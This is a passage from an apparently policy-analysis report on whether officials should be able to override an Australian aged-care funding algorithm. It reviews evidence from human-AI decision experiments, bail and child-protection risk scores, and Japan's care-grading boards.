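In this county, someone who departed from a fixed formula in a quarter of cases made fewer mistakes than the formula would have. The data are interim and cover only one county, but the result counts against the view that Grove and Meehl's older research settled the matter in favour of formulas. It may be partly explained by the fact that the recommendation depends on how much risk the county will tolerate, as well as on the scores. A more lenient setting might have made the formula look better. The boundaries between Australia's funding levels are also partly a policy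 choice, so a clinician who objects to a level may be objecting to where the government set the boundary.

### Who does better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of this evidence, and it helps to explain why the results differ so much. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

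People working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. For tasks that involved choosing between set options, that loss was 0.27.

These averages combine two opposite results. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI system's own, by 0.54, where the system was better than people alone, but the combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same set of experiments, with the same kinds of participants and an AI system that was right 73% of the time in both. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

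Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, whether an override would help in Support at Home depends largely on whether assessors working alone would choose better levels than the algorithm, which nobody has tested. The split between experiments doesn't prove their explanation, because the tasks people do well may differ in other ways that make it easier to work with a machine.

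The experiments also varied so much that the average is of little use for judging any particular system. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI system's output and then had full discretion over the final decision in every case, rather than a power to overrule it only in exceptional cases.

### Advice that fits a hunch

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, the common worry that human reviewers will simply approve whatever a computer produces. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

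In the second experiment, the researchers found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, in which the participants were civil servants. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. That is plausible, but if it is right, officials might become less alert as the memory of the scandal fades.

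Dutch police officers also used advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed officers a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where police should go. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. People who behave like this can reject a bad recommendation, but they will also reject a good one if it contradicts a mistaken belief.

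In an American hiring experiment, by contrast, people followed biased suggestions. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers had participants pick three of five candidates to interview, first without suggestions and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a suggestion, which may be why they were so much more compliant than the European bankers and recruiters.

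For Joan and Frank, selective adherence is probably a bigger danger than blind acceptance. An assessor who thinks of Frank as a tough old man who manages well will see nothing odd in a low level for him, but may find the same level shocking for Joan. These reactions may have nothing to do with what the scored questions left out.

A score can also change what people are trying to achieve. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists who study government algorithms, had already found that people who saw a risk score made worse predictions than the score alone. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), they gave 2,140 members of the public simulated decisions about bail and about government loans for home improvements. In the loans task, seeing a risk score made participants more reluctant to take risks, which reduced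 the aid they gave by 8.3%. An assessor who sees "level 3" may similarly start to think about whether Joan fits level 3, and less about what she needs to stay at home, although the participants were not officials and an IAT result isn't a risk score.

### Explanations, practice and written reasons

Explaining the algorithm to the people who oversee it has so far done little to help. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither explanations nor showing the AI system's confidence level significantly affected how well people worked with it. Explanations didn't affect the Dutch police officers' trust either.

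Practice may not help much more. A policy brief by Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants couldn't identify and improve incorrect recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people failed to learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of using it. The two accounts may describe the same experiment. The University of Washington team had slightly more success with an implicit association test, a quick sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with it.

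It makes sense that explanations disappoint, because knowing how a formula combines its inputs doesn't help an assessor see whether it has left out something about the person she is assessing. A more useful explanation might list what the scored questions did and didn't cover, so the assessor could compare the list with what she saw.

These experiments didn't test a duty to give written reasons for an override. Such a duty could work differently from an explanation of the algorithm, because it requires assessors to name a fact the algorithm lacks, and they may find that they can't. When the European researchers interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so their employer and its guidance could matter as much as their own judgement.

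### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

Some of the best-known experiments in this field support a limited override, but for a reason that applies only partly to Australia. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". People were willing to use an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, and then tended to prefer a human forecaster, even when they had seen the human make bigger mistakes.

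In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 students had ranked on a maths test, from nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

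A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could move each forecast:

| Adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People seemed to want some control over the forecast and didn't much mind how little they got. In both experiments, those who could adjust the model made smaller errors than those who couldn't. This was because more of them used the model, not because they adjusted it well. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

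Australian assessors can't decline to use the classification algorithm, so letting them adjust its results slightly would not produce the gain seen in these experiments. It might produce a smaller gain by making assessors less tempted to slant their answers, though the experiments didn't test this.

Some participants in the first experiment saw the model's forecast for each student before making their own, and could then depart from it as far as they liked. Their forecasts were 8.2 points from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who hadn't seen it. Staying closer to the model helped in this task because its forecasts were more accurate than people's. But if the department wanted an assessor's independent opinion, it would have to ask for it before showing her the level the algorithm had assigned.

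### Whether people find the decision fairer

People may feel that a decision is fairer when a human has the power to change it, whether or not that makes it more accurate. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had to accept them. They were also more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. But these people were making the forecasts, so they were in the assessor's position rather than Joan's.

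In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the legal scholar Ari Waldman and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin asked members of the public to rate the legitimacy of short, invented examples of government decisions. The examples varied in how important the decision was, what data it used, how often it went wrong, and whether a human oversaw the algorithm. Human oversight made people see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate, especially for important matters such as parole and healthcare, and even when the decisions were likely to produce significant errors.

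That last finding suggests that an override might increase public acceptance, which matters for a programme that older people have to trust with intimate details of their lives. But if people approve of human oversight regardless of how many mistakes get through, a government could win their approval by appointing an official who almost never changes anything.

People answering surveys like this also judge the system from the outside. Joan might think an override very fair when it gives her level 4, but Frank, who has the same needs and gets level 3, might disagree if he found out. In an experiment, researchers could show people both outcomes side by side and ask them again how fair the override is.

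### What carries over to aged care

In most of these experiments the person had no information that the algorithm lacked. The forecasters in the American laboratory were given the same nine facts as the model, and the bankers were given the same six characteristics as the generic model, so it isn't surprising that they gained nothing by departing from its advice. An assessor has spent time with Joan, perhaps in her own home, and may have noticed unopened letters or an empty fridge, so the experiments are probably too pessimistic about assessors. But extra knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions, as the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies showed.

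Joan's correct level is partly a policy choice, so nobody can mark it right or wrong, as the European researchers could with sums and repayments. For the same reason, an assessor would learn less from experience than a banker, who eventually sees which loans were repaid. Researchers could still test whether assessors agree about who deserves an exception, and whether they respond to facts the questions omit or to something else.

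The department could run such a test with filmed interviews. It could show assessors 20 films, each with a completed IAT and the resulting level. In four of them, the person would have a serious need that no scored question captures, such as failing sight and a forced move to an unfamiliar house. A panel of clinicians would agree beforehand that only these four should be exceptions. Only some assessors would have to give written reasons. The department could then count how many of the four cases each group caught and how many of the other 16 it changed wrongly. It could also make two versions of the same film, with and without a persuasive daughter in the room, to test whether her presence affected assessors' decisions.

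## What happens when officials use discretion

Agency records show how officials decide when someone's income, liberty or safety depends on the result. Officials who can overrule a score have corrected some mistakes and introduced others, and in some places they have rarely overruled it. The records also show how differently officials treat similar people when they decide without a score. The Australian government says its algorithm solves this problem.

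### How much officials differ when they decide alone

Suppose one official puts 30% of her clients on the highest funding level and a colleague puts 15% of his on it. She may be more generous, or her clients may be frailer. If each official gets several hundred randomly assigned cases, their clients should be about equally frail, and a gap that large must come from the officials. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares the random assignment of asylum cases to a drug trial, with asylum seekers as the patients and judges as the treatments.

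Some of the best-known evidence comes from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that the result depended largely on which official decided the claim. An applicant's chances also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer. A chart based on the study, *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), shows that female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Those averages cover many courts, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the courts where women and men sat. Comparing judges within a single court that assigns cases at random would rule out that explanation.

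Comparisons between offices are harder to interpret. From 2017 to 2020, the New York asylum office approved applicants at about a sixth of the San Francisco office's rate, according to Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*. Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain all of a gap that large, but applicants were not assigned to offices at random, and the two offices may see different kinds of claim.

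Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied a decision closer to aged care, the award of a US federal benefit to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Applicants with similar recorded characteristics go to examiners at random, and some examiners approve more of them than others. The economists estimate that 23% of applicants were on the margin, meaning that a lenient examiner would approve them and a strict one would reject them. The same person can't be both eligible and ineligible, so some examiners must have been wrong about these applicants, but the variation doesn't show which examiners.

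That figure complicates both sides' arguments in Australia. It is large enough to support the government's worry about unaided judgement. But the American disability programme already relied heavily on fixed rules, and examiners still reached different conclusions about the same kind of applicant.

The Australian evidence on variation is much weaker. The department's figures on level 4 approvals under Home Care Packages compare whole jurisdictions, and nobody appears to have compared delegates who drew their cases from the same queue. The department could still make that comparison from its old records. If the delegates in one organisation each took the next file in the queue, differences in how often they approved level 4 would measure the variation that the algorithm was meant to remove.

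The same method could show how much of the old variation survives in assessors' answers. The department could take assessors who are given the next person in the queue and compare the functional independence scores they record. (It would have to compare clinical and non-clinical assessors separately, because they see different people.)

### The outcomes nobody sees

Disagreement between officials and an algorithm is easier to measure than who is right. As in the Wisconsin bail trial, the records show only what followed from the official's choice. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, the records show what the defendant did next, but if the judge jails a defendant against its advice, nobody learns whether that person would have missed their court date.

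Child protection has a milder version of the problem. A child whose case the agency doesn't investigate may still appear later in hospital records with an injury, but nobody knows whether an investigation would have prevented it. In aged care, if an assessor could raise Joan to level 4, the department would see how she managed on level 4 but not how she would have managed on level 3.

Random assignment helps here too, because researchers can compare what happens to similar groups of people when one group gets a strict official and the other a lenient one. Maestas and colleagues made this comparison for applicants for a disability benefit. They estimated that, among applicants whose result depended on which examiner they got, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit.

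### Bail judges and a points system

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this idea to overrides. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A points system used facts such as age and earlier convictions to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and it recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Its designers had derived the points from past cases, but the tool applied them as a fixed rule, so it resembles the Australian algorithm more than most systems in this field do.

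The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of all cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release someone and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

To work out how the algorithm would have done alone, the economists needed to know how defendants would have behaved if the judges had followed it. They began with judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so few outcomes were missing for defendants in that group. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so these judges' defendants resembled those of other judges. The economists then used the trend across all the judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores.

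The result depends heavily on this step. Without it, an analyst could only guess how the people in jail would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the analyst assumed that all of those people would have offended or that none would have.

A judge may override the algorithm because she has noticed something about Ben, or because she would release more people in general. To separate skill from leniency, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. An Australian study would need a similar correction. Assessors could please their clients by raising everyone by a level, so a fair test of their judgement would compare their levels with the algorithm's at the same total cost.

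On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The judges released about 31,400 people, so roughly 750 more people missed court or were arrested. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

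These better judges overrode the score about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used the facts that the score left out differently. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Most of the judges repeatedly saw grounds for an exception, which Meehl called a "broken leg", where there were none.

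When judges jailed people whom the algorithm would have released, those people were more often homeless, non-white or without a recorded phone number than the low-risk defendants who went free. They also had longer criminal records, so the comparison doesn't prove prejudice. But they were the people harmed if the judge was wrong to override the algorithm. The equivalent in Australian aged care would be a power to lower someone's funding.

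The judges in the study generally decided from a written report, before the hearing and without speaking to the defendant, which matters for the choice between assessors and delegates. If Parliament gave the override to delegates, as the Ombudsman recommends, they would be in much the same position, reading about Joan in a file without having met her. The department also couldn't simply reserve the power for its best people, because even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones.

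The judge in the Wisconsin trial, who made fewer mistakes than a bail formula, may have been similar to the best tenth of these judges. A trial of one judge can't show how common such judges are.

### Mistakes and other aims

Bail suits this kind of research because the law in that city gave judges one aim, to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new crime. Sentencing suits it less because judges may also consider how much a defendant is to blame. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score for people convicted of felonies in Virginia. The score influenced judges, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as likely to reoffend. That leniency was an error if a sentence should depend only on the risk of another crime, but not in the view of a judge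 who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old.

Joan's assessor could disagree with her level in either way. The assessor may think that the algorithm has made a mistake about how much help Joan needs, or may accept its measure of need but think that lonely people deserve more than the government has decided to give them.

Albright (2023) examined a change in Kentucky that helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information in a risk score. Judges already saw defendants' risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation of lenient bail, but only for defendants below a cut-off. The recommendation added no facts about the defendant, yet it increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame, since they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently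 went on to offend.

Among defendants with the same risk score, the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white people in who got lenient bail. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite two reasons from an earlier version of Albright's work. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. Everyone below the cut-off got the same recommendation, but who benefited depended on judges' discretion to reject it, a danger that a uniform rule avoids.

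Albright studied judges' decisions rather than what defendants did later, so missing outcome data don't affect the finding. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is perhaps the most closely studied place where officials can overrule a score in a social service. Since August 2016, staff at its child protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect. The score comes from a statistical model trained on past cases to predict whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. For scores at the top of the scale, the software recommends an investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

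For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong data about some families, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject some recommendations. They rejected 34% of these overall, and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

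This is encouraging evidence from real decisions about children, but it mostly concerns a different power from the one in dispute in Australia. The fault had often replaced part of a family's history with zeros, and the workers could look up the correct history in the county's database. They were compensating for bad inputs, which Australian delegates can already send back for correction.

The researchers also do not know which families truly needed an investigation. They judged the workers mainly by the corrected score, so a worker who agreed with it counts as right even if the model was wrong about that family. As a further check, they compared investigated families in the same band of displayed scores. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' choices,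 but only for families they chose to investigate.

### Two answers about race in one county

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues asked which children in Allegheny County would have been investigated if the tool had decided alone. The county later told the researchers that their data had errors and sent them a better set. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data, which covered about 35,700 children. The table shows the corrected shares of children investigated.

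| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone, 2016–18 (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers who could see the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The tool alone would have investigated more children of both races, which inflates the gap a little, but its relative disparity was also larger. It would have investigated Black children 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often for the workers. The workers narrowed the gap partly by discounting old information. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years earlier had no bearing on how a family was doing now.

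Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the tool alone or the workers were more accurate. With the original data, the tool was right more often, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but with the corrected data the workers were, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Both comparisons also depend on what happened to children after the decision whether to investigate, and that decision affects whether the agency finds anything.

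Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, seem at first to contradict this, because they credit the tool with reducing racial disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop it. Using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, they compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool. Before, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child. With the tool, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, and by 6.0 points in the highest-risk group, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the recommendation.

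The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who didn't have it. In Allegheny County, workers who could overrule a score treated Black and white families more equally than decisions based on the score alone would have, and probably more equally than workers did without the tool. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for the Australian dispute over an override. Critics who point to Home Care Packages as a better system are making the same comparison as Rittenhouse and colleagues.

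Rittenhouse and colleagues also plotted the racial gap for each of 29 workers and found fewer very large gaps after the tool arrived. A score can therefore reduce variation between officials even when it doesn't bind them. Across all scores, the drop in the racial gap partly wore off in later years, but it lasted in the group where the software recommended an investigation by default.

One measure of whether families were better off was the number of referrals that workers declined to investigate but in which a court removed a child within six months. These missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The measure partly avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, because the agency can still learn later about a family it did not investigate. However, it misses children who were harmed but not reported again.

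### A trial that used hospital records

The strongest evidence that officials and a score can work well together comes from a randomised trial in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random share of families, they could look at a risk score much like the one in Allegheny County, and they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of those cases. The software made no recommendation, so the workers had nothing to formally override.

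Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among the children whose scores the teams could see. The agency carried out no more investigations than before, but it investigated different families. It did not investigate more of those with high scores.

The score seems to have helped by summarising the family's history in a single number, which left workers more time for the new allegation, which the score did not cover. According to notes of their discussions, teams with the score talked more about who had custody, the other children in the home, and recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

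Nobody tested the algorithm alone, because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated its results by sorting the children into groups. Where the team and the algorithm would have made the same choice, the outcome is in the records. Where the team investigated and the algorithm would not have, the researchers assumed in the algorithm's favour that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation. Where the algorithm would have investigated and the team did not, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

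Even with these generous assumptions, the algorithm alone had no clear advantage over workers who could see its output. Grimon and Mills write that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation. This slightly overstates the result, because under realistic assumptions the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

An Australian assessor has less of an advantage over the algorithm than these workers had. The Colorado algorithm had no information about the event that prompted the call, whereas the aged care algorithm uses answers the assessor has just recorded. Her only extra information is whatever the scored questions left out, which may be important for a few people and trivial for most. The trial is better evidence for letting people add facts that a system lacks than for letting them revise its assessment of facts it already has.

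### When officials leave the power unused

Allowing officials to override an algorithm can make little difference in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a score from a questionnaire to put unemployed people into one of three categories, which determined what help they could get. This system is probably closer to the Australian arrangement than any of the American examples. Clerks could change the category, but did so in well under 1% of cases.

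That rate could mean that the scoring suited nearly everyone, or that clerks lacked the time or confidence to challenge it. An override rate alone doesn't show whether an algorithm is good or bad, whether the rate is the bail judges' 18% or close to zero in Australia. If Australian delegates used an override as rarely as the Polish clerks did, it would change fewer than 2,000 results in 200,000 assessments.

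American immigration officers kept deferring to the software they used to decide whether to detain someone, even after the government changed it in June 2017 so that it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers overrode the software only slightly more often after the change, although it now recommended detention for far more people. If they had been using their own judgement, they should have overridden it much more often. Supervisors, who had to approve overrides, also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release someone, which cancelled out some of the small increase.

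Outside pressure can also change how officials use their discretion without improving it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more closely just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct before trial barely changed. The Australian department already monitors how assessors use the overrides they still have. If it watched a new power closely and questioned people who used it often, it might reduce the number of overrides without improving their quality.

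Officials can also stop paying attention to a score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare morning and afternoon meetings in a county in the western United States, where software could display a child protection score only in the morning. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and chose a gentler form of investigation for some others. Decisions about high-risk cases didn't change, and the effects faded after the early months. This may reassure people who fear that a score will crowd out human judgement, but it also suggests that governments may not be able to keep decisions consistent through advice alone.

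How officials learned the job may matter too. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny workers who recognised the wrong scores had learned to make these decisions before any score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without one. That may be fine when the score is good, but newer staff may also be less likely to notice when it is wrong. Australian delegates last chose home care levels for themselves in October 2025. If the ban lasts for years, an override introduced afterwards would go largely to people who have never chosen a level themselves.

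## Care funding formulas in other systems

Clerks in Polish job centres could change the category a person's score put them in, but almost never did. Japan's care boards change tens of thousands of computer results a month. Germany, two American states and Australia's disability scheme have also used or planned formulas to decide how much care a person gets. These systems differ widely in what a human may do about a result that looks wrong.

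### Japan's computer and its boards

Japan's public long-term care insurance places each person who qualifies in one of seven grades, two for people who need "support" and five for people who need "care". According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *要介護認定の迅速化・正確性確保について* (2024), a set of slides on faster and more accurate grading, a person applies to their municipality, which sends a surveyor. The surveyor answers 74 fixed questions and adds free-text notes, and the person's doctor writes an opinion.

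Software uses the answers and five items from the doctor's opinion to estimate how many minutes of care the person needs. It makes a separate estimate for each of eight kinds of help, such as eating, using the toilet and managing behaviour that can come with dementia, and adds them up. A total of 93.2 minutes, for example, puts someone on care grade 4. Like the Australian algorithm, the software applies fixed rules.

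A board of experts in health, medicine and welfare then reviews the computer's grade. The mayor appoints the members for two years, according to the Japan Association of Geriatric Health Services Facilities. Municipal employees can't normally be members, and nobody who surveyed an applicant can sit on the panel that decides that applicant's case. The board reads the surveyor's notes and the doctor's opinion, so facts outside the fixed questions can affect the grade, unlike in Australia, where the assessor's notes can't change the result.

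The board mainly considers whether looking after the person takes more or less work than the computer estimated. Matsuyama City's *変更申請をされる場合に確認していただきたい事項*, a guide to requesting a change of grade, lists grounds a board may not use, including facts the computer has already counted, the person's age or diagnosis, and whether they live at home or in an institution. Under these rules, a woman with failing sight could probably get a higher grade if her notes showed she needed extra help. Her landlord's plan to sell the house probably wouldn't count, because it isn't part of her physical or mental condition.

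### How often the boards change a grade

The most detailed figures come from *要介護認定事務の簡素化・効率化等についての調査分析* (2017), a study by the consultancy Mitsubishi UFJ, funded by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. It covers 759,339 people who applied to renew their grade in the first three months of 2016. Boards raised the computer's grade in 11.7% of cases and lowered it in 3.1%.

| Computer's grade | Estimated minutes of care | Board raised it | Board lowered it |
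|---|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | Under 25 | 83.9% | – |
| Support 1 | 25 to under 32 | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Support 2 | 32 to under 50 | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Care 1 | 32 to under 50 | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Care 2 | 50 to under 70 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Care 3 | 70 to under 90 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Care 4 | 90 to under 110 | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Care 5 | 110 or more | – | 2.8% |

Support 2 and care 1 cover the same range of minutes, and boards choose between them mainly by whether the person's condition is stable and whether the person can understand services meant to prevent decline. Some of the changes in the table are therefore not disagreements about how much care someone needs. But even excluding all cases raised from support 2 or lowered from care 1, boards changed at least 11.6% of all results.

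The top row shows that the computer classified 16,401 people renewing their grade as no longer eligible for any help, and that boards kept 13,762 of them in the system.

More generally, boards mostly moved people back towards the grade they already had, and were much readier to prevent a loss than a gain. When the computer put someone below their previous grade, boards raised the result in 45.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% of other cases. These increases made up about four-fifths of the total. When the computer put someone above their previous grade, boards lowered the result in 12.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% of others.

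This may be reasonable, because if a person's answers vary a little from one survey to the next, a small drop in the estimated minutes may be noise, and the old grade is useful evidence of their real needs. Boards changed results more often when the total was close to a boundary between grades, which fits that explanation. But board members may also dislike taking help away from people. An Australian official with the power to override might similarly protect people who had more money under an earlier assessment, but that would not help first-time applicants like Joan.

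Boards can help people when the computer fails to detect that their needs have grown. Hitachi City's *区分変更申請の精査について* reports that 876 people asked for a new grade in the 2022 financial year because their condition had worsened. The computer gave 112 of them the same grade as before, and the board raised 64 of those. The city had reservations about the number of requests because it thought some came from people whose condition had barely changed, and each request cost about 10,000 yen to process.

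The Japanese experience shows that a country can let experts change a formula's result in millions of cases without making the formula irrelevant, since about 85% of the renewals kept the computer's grade. These figures don't show that the boards were right, because nobody has compared what happened to similar people whose grades one board raised and another did not.

### Turning the boards' decisions into rules

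Some of the boards' changes have pointed to a fault in the formula. Of the people whom the computer put on care grade 4 in early 2016, 12,314 couldn't swallow. Boards moved 48.8% of them up to grade 5, compared with 5.9% of everyone else on grade 4. The survey already covers swallowing, so boards seem to have thought either that the software gave too little weight to this common problem or that the notes described work, such as tube feeding, that the software's estimate left out.

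A better formula could deal with much of this, and would be fairer than leaving it to boards, which raised the grades of only about half of these people. The ministry had already made such a correction for dementia. Early versions of the software underestimated the needs of people with dementia who could still move about easily, which is close to the Inspector-General's criticism of the Australian algorithm. From 2003 boards could use a special adjustment to raise them by up to two grades. In 2009 the ministry built the adjustment into the software.

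To do so, researchers used data from a 2007 pilot with 34,401 cases. They selected people who had marked dementia, moved around fairly independently and had estimates below 70 minutes, then worked out which answers distinguished those whom boards had raised from those whom boards had left unchanged. The software now adds up points for those answers. If the total passes a cut-off, it moves the person up a grade without waiting for a board to act, and a few people move up two. In early 2016 it moved up 26,513 people, about 3.4% of renewals.

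Japan could make this correction because it had a record of experts disagreeing with the computer. Australia's ban on overrides means that the department has no such record for home care levels. (The method also has a weakness, since it copies the boards' mistakes along with their insights.)

### Differences between municipalities

Each Japanese municipality is responsible for its own decisions, so a person's grade could depend on where they live. A national average would not show such differences, because boards would change about 15% of results overall whether each changed 15% or half changed none and the rest changed 30%.

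Japanese governments have long treated the variation as a problem. In 2007 prefectures were running a course for board chairs and municipal staff to make decisions more uniform, according to WAM NET's *要介護認定に係る各種研修事業について* (2007). Nara Prefecture's *介護給付や要介護認定の地域差分析等* (2018) compares the area's municipalities on how often their boards changed results and on the results the computer gave. The second comparison matters for Australia too. Because all the municipalities use the same software, differences in its results between similar populations come from how surveyors answer the questions.

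The ministry now sends specialists to watch boards at work and advise them. It also gives municipalities software that shows whether their surveyors give the same answer to particular questions unusually often, and whether one panel of a board changes more results than another. The Australian department could check its own assessors in the same way whether or not it allowed overrides.

Boards have changed a smaller share of results over time. In April and May 2008, they raised 20.4% of results and lowered 7.4%, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *二次判定での一次判定結果の変更割合の比較* (2009). A year later, under revised criteria and before a temporary measure for people renewing their grades, they raised 18.6% and lowered 3.1%. By the time of the 2017 study, they changed about 10% of results overall. The decline could mean that the formula improved, that boards became more consistent,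 or that pressure to conform made them reluctant to depart from the computer's result, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

### Saving the boards for doubtful cases

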